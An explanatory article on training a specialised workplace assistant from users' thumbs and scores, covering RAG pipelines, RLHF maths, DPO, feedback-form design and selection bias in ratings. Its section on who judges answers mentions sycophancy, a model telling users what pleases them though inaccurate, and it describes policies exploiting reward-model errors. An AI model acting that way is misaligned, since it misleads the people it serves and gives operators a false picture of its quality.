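# Training a specialised workplace chat assistant on its users' ratings

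## What does it mean to align a workplace assistant with its users?

A workplace assistant is a chat system that a company deploys to answer questions from its staff or customers in a limited field, such as leave, expenses, IT faults or product support. Many of these systems let users judge answers in the chat window with a thumbs-up, a score or a ticked reason. These judgements are called interface ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly, so a company that collects interface ratings might hope to use them to train its assistant. Few companies have published a full account of doing so, and most of the evidence comes from consumer chatbots, coding assistants and simulations.

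To align a language model is to train it to act as some person or group intends. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed to train models that follow the user's intentions and are helpful, honest and harmless. A workplace also has an employer, who wrote the rules the assistant explains and is responsible for what it tells people.

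### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an employee flies home from a customer visit in Munich, lands at half past ten at night and takes a taxi. The next morning she asks her firm's assistant a question about the trip and then types, "Can I claim the taxi?" The firm's travel policy reimburses up to 60 euros for a taxi, with a receipt, if the flight lands after ten at night.

A language model alone could not know this, because the policy is an internal document. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) notes that company assistants increasingly rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and the model then answers from them. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such system, NVInfo, the internal assistant of the chip maker NVIDIA, which serves more than 30,000 employees. A system of that design would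 handle the taxi question roughly as follows.

A router, itself a language model, reads the question and sends it to one of several specialised branches. NVInfo has seven, including branches for corporate policies, holiday calendars, earnings reports and the cafeteria menu. The taxi question belongs in the policies branch. If the router sends it to the earnings reports branch, every later step searches the wrong documents. Shukla and colleagues describe a real case in which an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the router sent the question to the holiday calendars branch.

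A model then rewrites the question, since "Can I claim the taxi?" means little without the turns before it. The new version might be "reimbursement of airport taxi after business trip", and the model adds a few variants to widen the search. At NVIDIA, this step once wrongly expanded "RESS planning team", where RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services, into "Resource Planning team", and the employee got no answer.

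Next, a retriever looks for passages close in meaning to the rewritten question, and a re-ranking step puts them in order and drops duplicates. The order matters because the answering model can read only a limited amount of text. If last year's travel policy, with its 80-euro limit, takes the current one's place, the model will probably write a fluent answer with the wrong limit.

A model writes the answer only at this stage. Its instructions can restrict it to the retrieved sources, as in *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Structured Enterprise and Internal Data* (2025). It may still invent a detail or combine good passages badly. A last step attaches citations so that the employee can open the policy and check the answer. Some assistants don't write an answer when they have too little information. The human-resources assistant studied in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*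 (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026), at a technology firm with more than 300,000 employees, shows plain search results instead.

The employee sees a paragraph and a link. If she rates the answer, her rating reflects the combined result of routing, rephrasing, retrieval, ranking, writing and citation, but standard RLHF changes only the model that writes the answer.

### The three stages of RLHF

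In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and a formula written by its designer scores them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is often hard to define and that programs exploit loopholes in the formula. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer about taxi fares, for example, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the scoring rule from such choices.

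Ouyang and colleagues set out the standard three training stages when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which annotators write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate those answers. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, some from customers and some written by the annotators.

The second stage produces a reward model, which predicts how well people would rate an answer. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, that is, two answers to one question with a label saying which one the annotator preferred. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model gives every answer a number, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

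P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here x is the question, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for them, and e is about 2.718. Suppose A is "Yes, up to 60 euros, because your flight landed after ten; attach the receipt", with a score of 1, and B is "Please consult the travel policy", with a score of 0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would prefer A. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 in 100, and if A scored 3 points higher than B, about 95.

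Training compares these predictions with the labels. If the annotator preferred A, the penalty for this pair is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; if the annotator preferred B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average penalty over all pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0, so a score has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift the scale so that the human-written answers averaged 0. A thumbs-up on a single answer fits the formula badly because there is no second score to subtract. Even for comparisons between answers, the formula has been questioned. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that it came from matching players in games, and ask why it should carry over to a setting where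 annotators compare each answer with very few others. In practice it works tolerably. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of annotators outside their training data about 70% of the time, close to the rate at which annotators agree with one another.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. The usual name for the model in this role is the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

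J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the model before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over questions x and the answers y that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For one question, it is the sum over all answers of π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), which is zero when the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

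Suppose that the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each, with the scores of 1 and 0 from before. Its average reward is 0.5 and its penalty is 0, so J is 0.5. A policy that gives A 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.9. Its divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5), about 0.37. With β at 1, J comes to 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, hardly better than staying put, and the best policy is a milder one that gives A 73% of the time, for a J of 0.62. With β at 0.02, the value that Ouyang and colleagues used, the 90% policy reaches 0.89, and it pays to go further and give A practically always. (Real answers run to many words, and the divergence adds up over them, so 0.02 restrains a real model more than it does this toy one.)

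The penalty exists because the reward model can be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes training policies against one reward model with different penalty strengths and asking people to judge the results. Past a certain point, raising the predicted reward made the summaries worse.

### From summaries to many reward signals

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from pairwise preferences to two independent papers published in 2011, which focused on robots and simulated agents. The form now familiar for language models took shape in OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and found that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on their judgements outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

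InstructGPT extended this in 2022 from one task to the many that OpenAI's customers typed in. Annotators preferred the answers of its smallest version to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. A less famous result, closer to the taxi question, comes from tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. On these, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

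Human preference has since become one reward signal among several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert that is updated online, traces this change through models with published training recipes. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 problems whose answers a program can check without a reward model. DeepSeek R1 reversed the emphasis, with long training on checkable reasoning problems first and preference reward models later helping to refine the result. For several 2026 models, developers trained separate specialist models and then taught one final model to reproduce all their skills. Kimi K3 learned from nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten.

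A company that deploys an assistant today therefore starts from a model that has already been through all this. That model would be the π₀ in the company's own training, and its users' ratings would be a small, late addition to the earlier training signals. To improve the model, the ratings would have to contain information that those signals lacked.

### Paid annotators and working users

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contractors, who did not use it for their work. They chose the contractors by a screening test, gave them detailed written guidelines and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The guidelines define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and explain what to do when these conflict. The contractors put helpfulness first during training, but for the final evaluations they had to rank truth and harmlessness above it in most cases.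 They generally skipped material that they lacked the expertise to judge. Even with this preparation, two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. The process is also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000. He says that the data arrives weekly and that the buyer often has to throw away some of the early data.

The employee with the taxi receipt has an expense claim to file. Nobody has told her what a thumbs-up should mean, or whether a correct but unwelcome answer deserves one. She sees only one answer, so she compares it with the one she hoped for. She may not check the policy at all. Ali and colleagues surveyed 25 employees, and 13 said they never or rarely clicked the sources under a generated answer. Nineteen said they would rephrase the question after a poor answer. As Ali and colleagues say, the survey is far too small to represent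 the firm, but its results are what one would expect from busy people.

The user does know her own situation. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their annotators did not write the prompts and may have misunderstood what the real users wanted. An outside annotator who reads "Can I claim the taxi?" does not know when the flight landed, and would be no better than NVIDIA's rephrasing model at guessing what RESS means. The questions also change after launch, as policies and products do. Shukla and colleagues say that company assistants often get worse once in service, partly because the subject matter and what users want change. These seem to be the main reasons for a company to want its own users' judgements, besides the fact that they are free.

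In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such judgements contain information that a model could not infer without them. They collected 1,000 cases from real chatbot conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had a model revise the answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without. A large model fixed the fault in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without; a small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the fault, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's. These results suggest that a company that used a language model instead of its users to grade answers would miss many of the faults that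 users notice.

The figures from real conversations need some caution. A language model also decided whether each fault was fixed by checking the revision against the user's comment, which favours revisions written with the comment in view. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A companion experiment, in which the researchers planted known errors in good answers, deserves more weight. Agreement there was 0.81, and feedback still raised the small model's success from 43% to 78% and the large model's from 86% to 96%. Both experiments used written comments, which give much more information than a thumbs-down. In the real conversations, a filtering model judged that only 48% of the comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and that the rest expressed one person's wishes.

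Lambert records an open question about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, in which a model learns to tell users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. The employee's knowledge makes her a better judge than the contractor, but she also has a stake in the answer because she wants her money back.

### Liked, correct, permitted

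An employer presumably wants answers that users like, that are correct and that company rules allow. Because these often coincide, a rating is easily mistaken for a measure of all three. Suppose an employee asks whether she can claim an 85-euro taxi ride when the company reimburses at most 60 euros. "Yes, you can claim the taxi" would please her but mislead her about the other 25 euros. "You can claim 60 euros and must pay the rest yourself" is correct but might well earn a thumbs-down.

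RLHF provides no way to choose between these aims. OpenAI stated in its summarisation work that the method optimises for a desired behaviour once somebody has defined it, but does not determine what that behaviour should be. If interface ratings are the only reward, the formulas above favour whatever users like. They reward correctness and compliance with the employer's rules only to the extent that users can recognise these qualities and care about them.

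A preference pair records only that one answer was better than the other, and as Lambert notes, both may be wrong. In a RAG system, the error may also come from the documents. An assistant that faithfully cites an outdated travel policy gives a wrong answer, and retraining the model will not update the policy. *Iterate Until Retrieved* separates factual corrections from general feedback and turns each correction into a short note that the search step can find next time.

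The employer usually sets out in writing what the assistant may do. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gives a sample scope for a workplace assistant, which lets it summarise company policies in plain language and guide staff through the expense system, and has it encourage them to confirm with HR, IT or management before treating anything as final. A user in a hurry may find that encouragement tiresome. If an employee asks in one message whether she can claim a taxi and whether the reimbursement counts as taxable income, the firm may want the assistant to answer the expenses question and leave the tax question to the payroll office, even if the model could answer both correctly.

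Mixed requests like these are common, and models handle them badly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one company policy. These cases went wrong about three times as often as those involving a single policy. They then wrote 900 test questions for 30 simulated companies, each requiring a model to provide some things and avoid others in the same reply. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 33.1% of them wrong on average, and the best got 15.9% wrong. When Liu and colleagues split each question into its separate policies and retested five of the models, the error rates fell to between 2% and 4%.

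The researchers selected questions likely to expose failures, and an automatic judge scored the replies, so the 33.1% doesn't estimate how often assistants break the rules in daily use. For anyone planning to train on ratings, the kind of error matters more than this figure. Models tended either to give the permitted information along with something forbidden or to withhold both. An employee who asks two questions and gets no answer to either will notice and may say so, but if she gets the expenses answer with a paragraph of forbidden tax advice, she will probably be grateful for the advice.

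## What do interface ratings record, and who gives them?

Suppose the assistant cites last year's travel policy and tells the employee that she can claim up to 80 euros for her taxi, but the limit is now 60. If she notices the mistake, the options in the chat window largely determine what the company learns from her.

| Form of rating | What the trainer might receive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
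| Thumbs | A thumbs-down | The reason, how bad the answer was, a better answer |
| Star score | Two stars out of five | The reason, and what two stars mean to her |
| Ticked reason | "Inaccurate" | Which statement was wrong, and what is true |
| Free comment | "The limit is 60 now" | A label that a training program can use directly |
| Source rating | A thumbs-down on last year's policy | Whether the answer reported the document faithfully |
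| Choice between two answers | She prefers "60 euros" to "80 euros" | How much better it is, and whether it is correct |

### What each form leaves out

Thumbs take the least effort from the user, but the trainer may not know what the user was rating. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, tested a feedback form on users of the online marketplace eBay. The users disagreed on whether a thumb below a generated answer rated that answer or the whole AI feature. If the answer cites documents, the user could also be rating those. Separate thumbs beside each source would settle this in principle, though eBay's experts expected several sets of thumbs to confuse people and take more of their time. An employee would also have to open a cited document before she could judge it, and about half of the respondents in Ali and colleagues' survey rarely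 or never do.

A star score adds a degree of approval, but people judge answers differently when they score them than when they compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators score answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between the same answers in pairs. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, partly because two answers with equal scores counted as a disagreement if the annotator preferred one in the pair. The annotators also seemed to apply different standards. They gave higher scores to answers dense with information, but favoured accuracy when they saw two answers side by side. A company worried about its assistant giving wrong taxi limits therefore has a reason to show users two answers.

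A choice between two answers is already a preference pair, so it fits the Bradley-Terry formula without conversion. It can also separate answers that receive the same score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both scores and choices from paid annotators, and 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a consistent winner. The annotators could also reject both answers or say whether one was slightly better, better or much better, which a plain choice does not allow.

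Even careful choices are noisy. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they read the second one last, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators agreed only moderately until the researchers discarded outlying judgements and close calls, which they could do because three to five people had judged each pair. A workplace assistant normally has one judge per question, and she has to read two answers when she wanted one. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's interface in May 2023 avoided some of this work: users were asked whether a new answer was better, worse or the same only after they had requested one.

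The reasons users tick let a company count complaints and send them to the right team, provided that users understand the categories. The experts in the eBay study found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and one existing tool listed "Being lazy" as a reason without explaining it. Users doubted that they could recognise a legal or privacy violation. An employee may also not know that the assistant should have left her tax question to the payroll office.

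Free comments can contain the correction itself, but few people write good ones. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants to find out why. Some gave up when the assistant lost track of the task, because doing the work themselves was quicker. Others accepted answers after what one called a "gut check". Several knew an answer was wrong but struggled to explain why, and many repeated the request without adding detail. Some inexperienced users had not known they could give feedback.

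Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface in which users could highlight a passage and comment on it, get help with wording a complaint and compare versions. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. They said specifically what to change in 91% of their feedback with the new interface, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and their messages averaged 585 characters, compared with 242. But their feedback was not significantly clearer, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still theirs. They were volunteers who spent at least 20 minutes on each task, and employees using an assistant for routine work would probably tolerate less effort.

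### How the form affects the ratings

Companies have little published guidance on designing these forms. Frik and colleagues, from eBay and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Eight had no feedback tool. The researchers then asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess the tools of 12 products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find and how clear its wording was. They used the results to build a clickable prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers try it.

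Some existing tools hid the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons until the user hovered over the answer or pressed and held it. Nearly all the tools asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback or for as much detail about it. Some asked for both on the web but only for negative feedback on phones, so they would collect worse ratings from phone users even if the answers were the same.

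Most tools also did not explain who would see a rating or what the company would do with it, and some sent the rating before the user had seen any privacy notice. Most of the 13 participants did not mind eBay knowing who they were, and some wanted to be identified so that the company could follow up. Employees might feel differently about an assistant their employer runs.

In the prototype, the thumbs were below the generated content. A thumbs-down opened a form with eight optional reasons and a comment box. After submitting the form, the user saw a thank-you message with a link to withdraw the feedback. All the participants noticed the thumbs there, and most liked the ready-made reasons, partly because they thought the company would be more likely to act on sorted complaints. Most did not realise they could tick several reasons, and many overlooked the link.

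In the scenarios, the researchers asked each participant to imagine a particular fault, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer. When the fault seemed serious or technical, some participants looked for a way to report a problem or contact customer support instead of using the thumbs. A company that trains only on thumbs ratings could therefore miss some of its assistant's worst answers.

Frik and colleagues revised the form in response. They merged reasons that people had confused with one another, told users to choose all that apply, and recommended a separate "Report a problem" option. They also advise companies to accept a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without an explanation, since users who think they must explain may leave without voting.

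The tests are good evidence of what confuses people, but weaker evidence that the new form would produce better training data. The participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70, and 38% of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. Frik and colleagues did not measure whether the prototype produced more ratings, or more accurate ones, than ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. eBay funded the work, employed two of the authors and reviewed the manuscript, although the outside researchers ran the user tests.

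### A few users do much of the rating

Adobe published unusually detailed figures on who rates a workplace assistant. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, described the early use of an assistant built into Adobe's enterprise data platform. Across ten client organisations, users rated 10.7% of interactions positively and 13.1% negatively, and left the other 76% unrated. (Even this is a lot of feedback: Meta, whose case comes later, had a reaction rate of about 0.1%.)

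The averages hide large differences. Users at one organisation rated 39% of their interactions, those at another rated less than 8%, and those at two others rated none. About 30% of all the feedback came from one user. At one organisation almost nine in ten ratings were negative, while at another two in three were positive. The assistant may have worked better for some clients than for others, or a few people may have been harder to please, but the percentages don't show which.

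It is unclear what sort of person gives ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, most of whom had submitted feedback. More than three quarters were under 35 and 63% were men, but recruiting partly through AI forums may explain much of this skew. The researchers argue that the interface encourages quick, individual verdicts on performance and discourages discussion among users. Within a company, one department may rate much more than another.

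Adobe also measured errors directly and found that an early version of its assistant had an error rate of over 50%. In surveys and regular feedback sessions, however, users did not seem to think it was wrong that often. The ratings look closer to the measured error rate, since 55% of them were negative, but one person gave 30% of the ratings, so the match may well be a coincidence.

Maharaj and colleagues concluded that users react very differently to different kinds of error, and they sorted errors into three levels of severity:

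- **Severity 2:** the answer looks wrong, but the user can recover. The assistant might misunderstand the taxi question and answer correctly once she rephrases it. Years of using search engines have accustomed people to this.
- **Severity 1:** the answer looks wrong and the user is stuck, for example with a generic error message.
- **Severity 0:** the answer looks right and is wrong. This is the worst level, because such errors erode trust and may lead people to abandon the assistant. The 80-euro answer belongs here if the employee doesn't check the policy.

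Users are likely to give an error message a thumbs-down, but they probably leave a convincing wrong answer unrated, or even give it a thumbs-up. Ratings are therefore least likely to reveal the kind of error that Adobe considered worst.

Adobe used trained annotators to find these errors instead of leaving the job to its users. The annotators labelled conversations from the live system after Adobe had masked the data, and experts studied samples of the errors. One frequent Severity 0 error was a confident answer to a question outside the assistant's scope. Adobe added a classifier that rejected such questions, which removed most of these errors but also blocked some legitimate questions. Adobe then let users override a rejection, which changed a mistaken rejection from a Severity 1 error to a Severity 2 error. These changes made the assistant safer to rely on, but they could also have increased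 thumbs-down ratings, because people notice a mistaken refusal and tend to miss a convincing falsehood.

### How 80% satisfaction becomes 44% approval

Ratings can mislead even if every user judges correctly and rates honestly. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 800 of them satisfy the person who asked. Satisfied users rate 2% of the time and give 16 thumbs-up, while the 200 dissatisfied users rate 10% of the time and give 20 thumbs-down. The company calculates an approval rate of 44% (16 of 36 ratings), although 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

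This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when rated answers differ systematically from unrated ones. Collecting more ratings would not remove it. If the assistant gave a million answers and users kept the same rating habits, the company would have 36,000 ratings and an approval rate of 44%.

Treating a missing rating as approval or disapproval would not help either. Of the 964 unrated answers, 784 satisfied the user and 180 did not. Approval would be 1.6% if the company counted them all as failures and 98% if it counted them all as successes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that a user who does not copy an answer may still be satisfied with it.

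If the company knew how likely each kind of user was to rate, it could undo the distortion by dividing each rating by its chance of being given:

estimated satisfaction = Σ(fᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, pᵢ is the chance that the user would give that rating, and the sums run over all the ratings. A satisfied user had a 2% chance of rating, so each thumbs-up stands for 1 / 0.02 = 50 satisfied users, and the 16 thumbs-up stand for 800. A dissatisfied user had a 10% chance, so each thumbs-down stands for 10 dissatisfied users, and the 20 thumbs-down stand for 200. The estimated share of satisfied users is 800 / (800 + 200), or 80%.

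The company sees only the 16 and the 20. Those counts would be the same if 400 users were satisfied and rated 4% of the time, while the 600 dissatisfied users rated 3.3% of the time. They would also be the same if 900 were satisfied and rated 1.8% of the time, while the other 100 rated 20% of the time. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that there are two equations and three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two chances of rating. The ratings alone therefore cannot determine what share of users are satisfied.

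### Finding the chances of rating

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a deployed system with 34% approval and an estimated true quality of 83%. That estimate came from an earlier version of their method, so it cannot confirm that the method works. They also ran a simulation in which the true share of good answers was known. They took about 10,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted the higher-scoring ones as good (62% of the full sample), and sorted the questions into 18 topics. Their simulated users rated some topics more than others, and rated bad answers up to ten times as often as good ones.

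The raw ratings gave an approval rate of 26%. Inverse weighting by topic raised it only to 38%, because it treated all users within a topic as equally likely to rate, when dissatisfied users still rated more. The best result, 55%, came from a model that also assumed about 7% of satisfied users rate and dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. The uncertainty range was wide, from 38% to 72%.

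The correction worked partly because the guess was good. The simulation drew satisfied users' chances of rating evenly from between 2% and 12%, which average exactly 7%. A real company could guess wrong, and the correction can then make the estimate less accurate. When Morandi and Viswanathan made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate, the raw approval rate was off by 2.5 points and the corrected rate by 12.5.

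Judging a random sample of answers, rated or not, is a safer way to find the missing quantity. If experts check 100 of the 1,000 answers and find 80 satisfactory, then about 800 of the 1,000 probably are, give or take 80. With 16 thumbs-up, that means about 2% of satisfied users rate. Recommender systems face the same problem, since people choose which items to rate, and *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that similarly use a small unbiased set to correct the weights. It also notes that unbiased ratings are costly and scarce. For a workplace assistant, the comparison is further complicated because experts judge whether an answer is correct, while a thumb records whether the user liked it.

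Even accurate weights make the estimate less stable. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists high variance among the known weaknesses of weighting. In the example above, each thumbs-up counts 50 times. If one enthusiast gave five of the 16 thumbs-ups, roughly the share that Adobe's busiest user had, that person's opinion would represent 250 answers.

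For training, the overall approval rate matters less than how answers compare with each other. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 answers are short and 500 are long, and that 450 of the short ones and 350 of the long ones satisfy the user. With the same 2% chance of a thumbs-up from a satisfied user and 10% chance of a thumbs-down from a dissatisfied one, the short answers get nine thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, and the long ones get seven and 15. Approval is 64% for short answers and 32% for long ones. Both figures are well below the true satisfaction rates of 90% and 70%, but the short answers still rank higher, as they should.

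Now suppose that dissatisfied readers of short answers rate 28% of the time and dissatisfied readers of long answers only 4%, perhaps because they give up before they reach the rating buttons at the bottom. The short answers get nine thumbs-up and 14 thumbs-down, a 39% approval rate. The long ones get seven and six, or 54%. The totals are still 16 and 20, so the company's dashboard looks the same. But a model trained on these ratings would learn to write long answers, which satisfy fewer people.

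## How are ratings turned into training data?

A reward model learns from preference pairs, but an employee who clicks a thumb under the taxi answer has seen only that answer. The company therefore stores an unpaired rating, which labels a single answer good or bad. NVIDIA's assistant gathered 1,224 of these ratings, 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. Shukla and colleagues report that about 800 people were asking it some 2,000 questions a week at the time. NVIDIA used the ratings, together with experts' corrections, to fine-tune the router and the rephrasing model, but did not train the answering model on them.

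A company that wants to train the answering model has to deal with the lack of a second answer to compare with each rated one. It can predict ratings with a classifier, build pairs from its existing data, or choose a training method that accepts single ratings.

### Predicting the thumbs-up

The smallest change to standard RLHF is to replace the reward model with a classifier that reads a question and an answer and predicts the chance p of a thumbs-up. The training penalty is −ln p for a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − p) for a thumbs-down, so a prediction of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22 if the user liked the answer and 1.61 if not. With NVIDIA's mix of ratings, a classifier that ignored the text and always predicted 60% would have an average penalty of 0.67. A useful classifier needs a clearly lower average on ratings it was not trained on. The reinforcement learning stage then uses p as the reward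 r(x, y), with the usual KL penalty. Meta did something similar with its chatbot users' reactions.

One difficulty is that ratings depend on the question as well as the answer. People who ask about the cafeteria menu rarely get bad news, while people who ask about late expense claims often do, so a classifier can predict many ratings from the topic alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows why this does less damage than one might expect, by proving that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the question leaves the best policy unchanged. Training the policy requires a reward that shows which of several possible answers to the same question is better. But a log seldom contains two rated answers to the same question, so the classifier has few examples from which to learn that comparison. It could predict new ratings well and still be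 of little use for training. Testing it on a few hundred direct comparisons, held back for this purpose, would reveal the problem.

The classifier also inherits the selection bias of the ratings, unless the company knows enough to correct it by inverse weighting.

### Building pairs

The most direct way to get a preference pair is to show the user two answers and ask which is better. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes how ChatGPT once offered him two answers so similar in content that choosing between them would have meant little. A company can avoid some of this noise by showing only pairs that differ in substance, but the user still has to read twice as much.

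The extra reading adds the least work for people who already review drafts as part of their job. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* describes a system in which a language model drafted two pieces of feedback on a student's work, and a teaching assistant picked one or wrote a better version. The researchers trained the model on these choices and used the system in two offerings of a university course, each with nearly 300 students and more than ten teaching assistants. In a blind study, judges significantly preferred its feedback to that of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. Customer support staff who check drafted replies before sending them could supply pairs in the same way, but the employee with the taxi receipt doesn't already review drafts at work.

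When several answers to the same question have star scores from users, the company can pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one chosen at random. Lambert notes that the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, were built this way. Workplace questions do repeat, but identically worded questions can need different answers. For example, the right answer to "How many vacation days do I have?" is different in Canada and in Germany.

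Pairing a liked answer with a disliked answer to a similar question yields many more pairs but is much riskier. Suppose one employee asks whether she can claim yesterday's taxi, and likes the answer "Yes, up to 60 euros". Another asks whether he can claim a taxi from last spring, and dislikes the answer "No, the deadline has passed". Both answers are correct, so pairing them because the questions look alike will teach the model to prefer yes to no. Requiring both questions to have the same retrieved passages and the same relevant facts would remove many of these false pairs, but also most of the extra data.

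Pairing a correction with the original answer gives more information than the other kinds of pair. If the assistant wrote "80 euros" and an expert changes only the number to 60, the label can refer only to that number. If the expert rewrites the whole answer, the pair also differs in length and tone, and the model may learn those differences instead. Users' own corrections need checking because the employee may be wrong about the rule, and Shukla and colleagues found that comments sometimes failed to identify the actual cause of the bad rating. But at NVIDIA, reviewing 250 thumbs-down ratings by hand took so long that the team considered it unworkable on a larger scale.

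A company with a corrected answer could train the model to imitate it and discard the original. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) did this by fine-tuning models on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of answers from 20,000 conversations. But when *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) trained a small model only on the preferred answers from a set of pairs, the rejected answers also became more probable. The two kinds of answer share a topic and most of their words, and nothing in the training discouraged the rejected ones. A model that learns to write "You can claim up to 60 euros" might also become more likely to write the same sentence with 80.

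### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from both answers in a pair without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective as RLHF: a high average reward minus a KL penalty. That objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π*(y | x) is the best policy's probability of giving answer y to question x, π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. In the earlier taxi example, A scored 1, B scored 0, each started at 50% and β was 1. The formula gives A a probability of 73%, the same as the best value found earlier.

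In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same question, so the Z(x) terms are equal and cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report, and it leads to this loss for each pair:

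L_DPO = −ln σ( β · ln[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β · ln[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

In this formula, π is the policy in training, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Each logarithm measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The derivation also shows that matching answers across similar questions is unsound, because different questions have different values of Z. These values do not cancel, so the loss counts the difference as part of the users' preference.

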